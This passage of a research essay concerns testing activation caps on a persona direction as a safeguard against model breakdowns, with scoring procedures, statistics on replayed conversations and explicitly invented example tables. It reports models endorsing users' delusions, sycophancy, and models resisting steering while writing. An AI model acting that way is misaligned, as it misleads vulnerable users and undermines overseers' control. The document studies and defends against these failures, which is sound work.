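The format of the tests may explain part of this. A multiple-choice question can be answered with one letter, which is too short to show much loss of fluency. Izawa and colleagues also had the models always pick the most likely token in the benchmarks but sample at random in the open-ended replies, where one unlikely word can make the rest of the reply less coherent. This is another reason Lu and colleagues' benchmark results cannot establish that their capped replies were as fluent as the uncapped ones.

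In the same experiments, suppressing a persona damaged coherence only when the steering was excessive, while amplifying one damaged it sooner and more sharply. This is somewhat reassuring for caps that push toward the Assistant. Editing three attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, also usually preserved coherence better than editing the residual stream. If a residual-stream cap causes too much damage, an experimenter could try a similar edit to the heads that write the persona direction, though this would test a narrower pathway.

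Simple automatic measures can still help find replies that need closer reading. *VISPA* (2026), which presents a method for steering models toward chosen values, reports reply length, repetition rate, gibberish rate and perplexity, which rose from 13.98 to 16.05 with steering. The experimenter should compare the distribution of each measure between the two arms, because the average length can stay the same even when some replies stop after five words and others never stop.

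### Why fluency can fail late in a replay

Even a small risk per token becomes serious over a long conversation. Suppose each capped token has a 0.1% chance of sending the text off course. About 5% of 50-token samples would contain such a failure, compared with 26% of 300-token replies and 95% of conversations with ten replies of that length. A fluency test on short answers would therefore reveal little of this risk.

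*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found that constant steering made Llama 3.3 70B less coherent over ten turns of conversation with a simulated distressed user. Two methods that edited only tokens below a threshold preserved coherence and caused less repetition. This is encouraging for capping, but those methods edited a single layer, while Lu and colleagues' caps act on several. The study also used the unsteered model to score how natural the steered text was, but only over the first 50 tokens of each reply, so this score could not detect failures later in a reply.

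Two of its other measures suit long replays. One is the share of sentences that closely resemble a sentence from an earlier turn. The other is the share of distinct four-token sequences in a reply that already appeared in an earlier turn. Both tend to rise in any conversation because each new reply has more text to match, so the experimenter should compare the tenth capped reply with the tenth reply in the baseline rerun, not with the first capped reply.

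Damage to one reply can spread to later ones only in a free-running replay, so a fixed-history replay may make a cap look safer than it is. Breakdowns often occur late in a conversation, so the experimenter has to score fluency in the same late replies used to calculate the harm rate.

### A scoring procedure

Raters should score four qualities separately, using definitions written before anyone generates the capped replies.

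| Rating | Question | What the rater should ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Target behavior | Does the reply do what the definition of the breakdown describes? | Grammar and style |
| Coherence | Is the reply grammatical, complete and logically connected? | Whether its claims are true or safe |
| Relevance | Does it respond to the user's latest message? | Whether it agrees with the user |
| Appropriate support | Does it give this user the help that a good reply would? | Length and a generally warm tone |

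A delusion experiment should score coherence separately from truth. Izawa and colleagues' coherence score also rewards the absence of hallucinations, so a fluent reply that endorses a delusion might score low. The baseline would then seem to contain more damaged text than it does, which would make the damage from the cap look smaller.

The definition of appropriate support depends on the conversation. For the user with the worried sister, the reply might need to take the sister's concern seriously and suggest talking to someone the user trusts. A flat refusal, like the generic reply in the first table, would pass or nearly pass the other three ratings but fail this one.

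The experimenter then mixes the replies from the baseline, the cap and the random-direction control, and removes any label that identifies the arm. A judge model scores each quality in a separate request, as in Bas and Novak, so that a low score for one is less likely to influence the others. The experimenter keeps replies that the judge cannot score in the total, as a separate category. Bas and Novak treated such replies as missing, which could make steered text look better than it was if garbled replies were harder to score.

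A reply counts as a success only if it avoids the target behavior and passes the other three ratings. In *AXBENCH*, Wu and colleagues enforced a similar rule by taking the harmonic mean of three scores from 0 to 2, which is zero if any score is zero. They also chose the steering strength on half the prompts and tested it on the other half. A combined score is useful for choosing a cap in this way, but the final results should include all four ratings, because a combined score can't show whether a reply failed because it was harmful or incoherent.

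The results should also give the share of replies below a coherence cutoff, not only the average coherence score. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* accepted settings that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence score. If the normal score is 95, this allows an average of 85.5, which could mean that every reply is slightly worse or that one in ten scores zero and the rest are unaffected. The second case creates much more uncertainty about the harm rate.

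People need to check the judge's labels on a sample of replies from every arm, with extra harmful and incoherent ones. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) gives a useful example, in which a human annotator rated 185 replies without seeing the judge's labels. Unsafe replies were overrepresented in the sample, and the annotator and judge agreed on unsafe compliance with a kappa of 0.86. For a capped replay, the experimenter should calculate agreement separately for fluent and damaged text, since the judge may be reliable on only one of them.

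The annotators may guess that a garbled reply came from an edited model, but a random-direction control that damages the text about as often makes it harder to guess which edit was responsible. If the judge is unreliable on damaged text, people can score all the damaged replies, of which there are 75 in the invented example.

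## Deciding what a result supports

Suppose an experimenter has ten documented conversations in which an open-weight model breaks down. The experimenter replays each one with its history fixed and samples 20 replies in each of three arms: a baseline rerun, random edits matched to the cap, and the cap itself. Suppose also that incoherent replies and refusals are rare in every arm. This table uses invented numbers to show how many of the 20 replies were harmful.

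| Conversation | Baseline | Random edits | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 16 | 3 |
| B | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| C | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| D | 16 | 13 | 4 |
| E | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| F | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| G | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| H | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| I | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| J | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) | 40 (20%) |

The cap lowered the harm rate by 40 points. Random edits of the same strength lowered it by 15, so the effect specific to the persona direction is 25 points. The experimenter has to decide how far to trust that figure and what to conclude from it about the cause of the breakdowns.

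### Why 200 replies count as about 30

Replies to the same conversation tend to resemble one another. Nearly every baseline reply to conversation A is harmful, so after the first few, the rest add little information. The within-conversation correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 for unrelated replies to 1 for identical outcomes. In the baseline column it is about 0.3. With $k$ conversations, $m$ replies to each and a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent replies that would carry the same information is

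$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{200}{1 + 19\times 0.3} \approx 30 .$$

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, addresses the same problem. Treating repeated samples of one prompt as independent makes the standard error too small, so the library estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of replies rather than single replies. In this example, the 95% margin of error on the 25-point effect is about 23 points with 30 effective replies per arm, but it would be about 9 points if all the replies were independent.

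Generating more replies to the same ten conversations would barely help. Even 1,000 replies to each would be equivalent to only about 33 independent replies. Spreading the original 200 replies over 40 conversations, five per conversation, would raise the effective number to about 91.

This penalty applies to claims about breakdowns of this kind in general. If the experimenter wants to explain only conversation A, its 20 replies count as 20 independent samples, because each was drawn separately from the same history. The cap reduced the number of harmful replies from 19 to 3, while the random edits reduced it only to 16. A difference of 13 replies out of 20 is very unlikely to be chance. The replies can therefore give a clear answer about conversation A while providing almost no evidence about other conversations.

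### Comparing each conversation with itself

Some conversations invite harm much more strongly than others, and this variation makes the overall rates imprecise. Subtracting the two counts within each conversation removes much of it. If $d_i$ is the difference in conversation $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average over $n$ conversations, the standard error of that average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

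*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula for two models that answer the same questions. Here, the cap and the random edits take the place of the models. The cap produced 13 fewer harmful replies than the random edits in conversation A, 2 more in B, and so on. The average was 5 fewer, or 25 points, with a standard error of 8.7 points and a 95% interval from about 5 to 45 points.

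A sign test only counts how many conversations improved. If an edit had no effect, and ties were impossible, each conversation would be equally likely to get better or worse. All ten would then change in the same direction with probability $2/2^{10}$, or about 0.002. The cap passes this test against the baseline, since harm fell in all ten conversations. But harm also fell in all ten with the random edits, so passing gives no evidence about the persona direction in particular.

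The comparison that matters is between the cap and the random edits. The cap did better in 8 of 10 conversations. A two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.11, above the usual 0.05 cutoff, while a paired t-test on the same data gives about 0.02. The p-values differ because the sign test ignores the size of each difference, and the cap's advantages in conversations A, C and D were far larger than its disadvantages in B and G.

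Ten conversations are too few to justify relying heavily on the smaller p-value. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. For grouped questions, it proposes a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. The safest reading is that the direction probably matters, but its effect could be anywhere from small to very large. The experimenter should also choose the test in advance, because picking whichever gives the smaller p-value would overstate the evidence.

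Testing several caps calls for a stricter significance cutoff. Three thresholds at each of four blocks of layers make 12 comparisons. Holm's procedure, one of the corrections in *evalci*, would require the smallest of the 12 p-values to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004.

### The strongest claim for each result

| Result | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Only the edit to the target direction prevents the breakdown | In these conversations, this model needed the displacement to break down |
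| Any edit of similar strength prevents it | The breakdown is easy to interrupt; nothing follows about the persona |
| The cap prevents it in some conversations | The displacement was necessary in those conversations, if fresh replies confirm the pattern |
| The breakdown continues unchanged after the displacement is removed | The displacement at the edited layers and tokens was not necessary |
| The cap did not remove the displacement | None |

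These claims assume that the baseline reproduced the breakdown and that damaged text, refusals and other off-target effects do not explain the result.

The invented test falls between the first two rows. Random edits account for 15 of the 40 points, and the target direction has an effect beyond theirs. The third row may also apply to conversation B, because the cap left 14 harmful replies there and did no better than the random edits. The experimenter would need new replies to B before giving it a separate explanation.

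Comparing a direction only with random ones is not enough to place a result in the first row. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering vectors with other vectors of the same length in two experiments. On an English-to-Spanish task, Llama responded only to the vector built for that task. On a present-to-past-tense task, Qwen responded at least as strongly to three other meaningful directions as to the intended one, and much less to a random direction. An experimenter who had tested a random direction but no unrelated meaningful one would have wrongly concluded that Qwen's response was specific to the intended vector.

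Even the result in the first row does not show that the displacement is *the* cause, because other conditions may have been just as necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between three levels of claim, taken from Judea Pearl. The lowest concerns association, such as whether the projection predicts harm. The next concerns the effect of an intervention, such as whether capping lowers the harm rate. The highest concerns a single event, such as whether a particular reply would have been safe if the projection had been normal.

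The replay supports a claim at the middle level. To make a claim about the specific reply the original user received, an experimenter would have to hold everything else fixed, including the random draws that selected each token, and nobody recorded those. With an open-weight model, an experimenter can rerun the conversation with and without the cap using the same random numbers, but the result then applies only to the rerun.

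Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings. For a persona experiment, "capping lowered the harm rate from 60% to 20% in ten replayed conversations" is safer wording than "persona drift caused the harm".

### A cap that left the behavior in place

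Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, provide a real case close to the fourth row. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents that described the same tasks but gave users different motives for using AI assistants. The users wanted to help others in the prosocial documents and to exploit them in the antisocial ones. Two further sets described users pursuing legitimate personal goals or simply completing a task.

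The models adopted the claims in their training documents, and their behavior changed too. In a trust game, a model starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. Models trained on the antisocial documents generally sent less than those trained on the prosocial ones.

All four kinds of model had also moved away from the Assistant along Lu and colleagues' axis, the antisocial models furthest. A change of persona could therefore have made them distrustful. Kumar and colleagues tested this with the released cap for Qwen, at layers 46 to 53, without adjusting its thresholds.

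| | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Average sent by prosocial models | $5.78 | $5.55 |
| Average sent by antisocial models | $4.01 | $3.29 |
| Gap | $1.77 | $2.26 |

The cap did not change how strongly the models endorsed the beliefs they had been trained on. With the cap applied, the average probability they gave to the matching answers was still above 0.99 in the prosocial models and about 0.97 in the antisocial ones. Kumar and colleagues describe the change in transfers as minimal, though the antisocial models' average fell by 18%. If displacement had produced the gap in transfers between the two groups, removing it should have narrowed the gap, but the gap widened by about 50 cents. With only three training runs per condition, the widening may be noise, but it does not support the persona explanation.

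The manipulation check was reasonably good at the capped layers. After the cap, the saved projections for the prompts fell short of their limits by at most 0.39, and the limits ranged from 21 to 64.5. The cap changed 56% to 75% of the activations at the last prompt token and 32% to 43% of those at generated tokens, counted across the eight layers. This supports the suspicion that a cap at Lu and colleagues' threshold edits the activations for a large share of ordinary text.

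However, Kumar and colleagues point out that they measured the displacement at layer 32, before any of the capped layers, so the measurement cannot show whether the cap restored the persona. They conclude only that the difference in behavior persisted under this intervention, not that they had removed every change in persona.

A second experiment addresses some of the remaining possibilities. Kumar and colleagues took the difference between the prosocial and antisocial models' activations as a direction. One end resembled personas such as the caregiver and altruist, and the other resembled the saboteur, spy and hacker. The cosine similarities had absolute values of 0.31 to 0.41, while the best matches for random directions usually reached about 0.05. This looks like strong evidence that persona explains the behavior.

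Steering along a combined persona direction at layer 32 changed transfers by at most $0.09, even at twice the natural difference between the models. On the original Qwen, the team tried several directions at layers 24, 32 and 40. The Assistant Axis at layer 24 had the largest effect, $0.42, which is about a quarter of the natural gap of $1.66. Kumar and colleagues conclude that personas "change with social priors, but are not responsible for them". The tests don't fully support that conclusion, because a persona may involve more than the few linear directions they edited. However, the steering results make those directions unlikely to be the main cause.

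These experiments used single-message prompts instead of replayed breakdowns, and the displacement came from fine-tuning rather than from anything a user had said. The result therefore does not contradict Lu and colleagues' case studies. It shows that displacement along the Assistant Axis can accompany a large change in behavior that capping the axis does not remove.

### Other explanations for an unchanged rate

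If capping the persona direction leaves the breakdown rate unchanged (a null result), something else inside the model may still cause the breakdown. The persona direction may be what *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls epiphenomenal, meaning that it can be read from the activations but doesn't drive the output. To test for another internal cause, the experimenter can patch in the whole activation from a matched conversation that went well. If this stops the breakdown and the cap does not, something outside the persona direction mattered.

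Redundant pathways are harder to detect. Suppose either the persona displacement or a separate tendency toward sycophancy is enough to make the model endorse a delusion. Capping only the persona direction might lower harm from 60% to 58%, and capping only the sycophancy direction might lower it to 57%, while capping both lowers it to 15%. Each single test would look like a null result even though both pathways contribute.

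Language models can also compensate for a missing part. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers removed an attention layer while a model recalled facts, and another attention layer increased its effect. MLP layers that normally reduced support for the answer also did so less. In the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost support. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text, but it was imperfect and noisy. Partial repair would shrink the effect of a cap without eliminating it, so it explains a weak effect better than no effect at all.

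*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes finding backup components by removing the main ones and then measuring which others have become more important. In a persona experiment, this would mean leaving the cap on and ablating other candidate directions one at a time. The paper also treats setting a value to zero and setting it to an average as different doses of one intervention, so a null result from one may not hold for the other.

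A model may even counteract the edit while writing. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026) used steering to push models off topic and found that they sometimes wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering continued. Llama 3.3 70B did this explicitly in 3.8% of cases. A model could in principle return to harmful replies in the same way, but something this rare would not explain a null result in which most replies remain harmful.

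The cause may also be in layers the cap did not reach, or in the weights. Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuning changed the attention and MLP weights, so the learned distrust could have influenced the answer before layer 46 or after layer 53. In a documented breakdown, by contrast, the same weights produce both the normal and the harmful replies. But training may still have made the model sycophantic whatever its persona. Replaying the conversation on a version of the model from before the suspected training would help test this.

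Finally, the experiment may be too small. With ten conversations, at least nine must improve for a sign test to give a p-value below 0.05. If a useful cap has an 80% chance of lowering the count in each conversation, that will happen only 38% of the time. With 20 conversations, the p-value will fall below 0.05 about 80% of the time.

The confidence interval shows which effects a null result rules out. Suppose harm falls from 60% to 55%, with 30 effective replies in each arm. Without pairing, the margin of error is about 25 points, so the true effect could be anything from a 30-point fall to a 20-point rise. The experimenter can claim that the displacement had little effect only if the interval excludes the smallest fall that would matter, which they should specify beforehand.

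### Successful safeguards and correct explanations

A developer deciding whether to deploy the cap in the invented test would care mainly about the fall from 60% to 20%. If the reduction holds on new conversations and the side effects are acceptable, the cap is a useful safeguard whether or not it corrected the original cause. A researcher explaining the breakdown can attribute only 25 points of the 40-point fall to the persona direction, and must also show that the cap worked by restoring the model's normal state.

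Shih and colleagues show how much these two standards can differ. For their translation task, they wrote prompts with ten example pairs, such as "dog" and "perro", and then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They tried to restore the correct behavior by editing the activation at the last token of the shuffled prompt. The table compares three edits at a single layer with a reference, which copied activations from the unshuffled prompt at that layer and every later one. Each figure gives an edit's effect on how strongly the model preferred the right answer, as a share of the reference's effect.

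| Edit at one layer | Qwen (verb tense) | Llama (translation) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

The successful vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering worked without recreating the activation that the correct prompt produced at that layer. This result does not show that steering always works this way, because Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model where steering was effective, and the natural state may be spread over several layers.

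Kumar and colleagues found a similar contrast when they steered along a direction for negative emotion. Steering by up to four times the natural difference between the prosocial and antisocial models changed transfers by at most $0.13. Steering by roughly 80 times that difference reversed the order, so the antisocial models sent more. The larger edit shows that the direction can influence transfers, but not that it produced the original gap.

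Activation capping at a moderate threshold has an advantage here because it moves the projection to a value that ordinary replies also reach. An experimenter can check this by comparing the size of the cap's edits with the natural difference between breakdown and normal activations at the same layers. If the cap works only when its edits are many times larger than that difference, it is a poor test of the explanation, though it may still be a good safeguard.

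Shih and colleagues' other experiment suggests a further check. They trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the state inside the network but left the written text alone. The models applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases on two versions of the task, compared with about 2% after random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had altered a value that the model went on to use and had not just pushed the model toward one answer.

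A persona has no such exact rule, but the experimenter can keep the cap on and vary the user's next message. After the long exchange about awakening, the user might ask for the model's name, for help with a worried sister, or for a poem. If the cap restored the Assistant, the replies to all three should resemble those the model gives in normal conversations. If it only made claims of awakening less likely, the other replies may still sound like the mystic.

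Reviews of the field also distinguish controlling a model's behavior from explaining it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as a mechanistic explanation by itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that steering may suppress visible symptoms without changing the underlying computation.

Some researchers argue that practical success is what matters, and this is a reasonable starting point for a safeguard. Joshi and colleagues reply that an edit can work on the tested examples and fail on others, and that developers need to know why it works to predict when it will fail. If the invented cap works by restoring the Assistant persona, it should do little for breakdowns that occur without displacement, and the developer will need another safeguard for those. If it works mainly by making the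 model cautious, it may help with those breakdowns too, but it will probably also interfere with conversations that were going well.

A replay may correctly identify displacement as the cause of a breakdown, but the cap that prevents it may still not be worth using. If the breakdown occurs once in 100,000 conversations and the cap makes the model refuse harmless questions every day, the developer might prefer a written reminder or a change in training.
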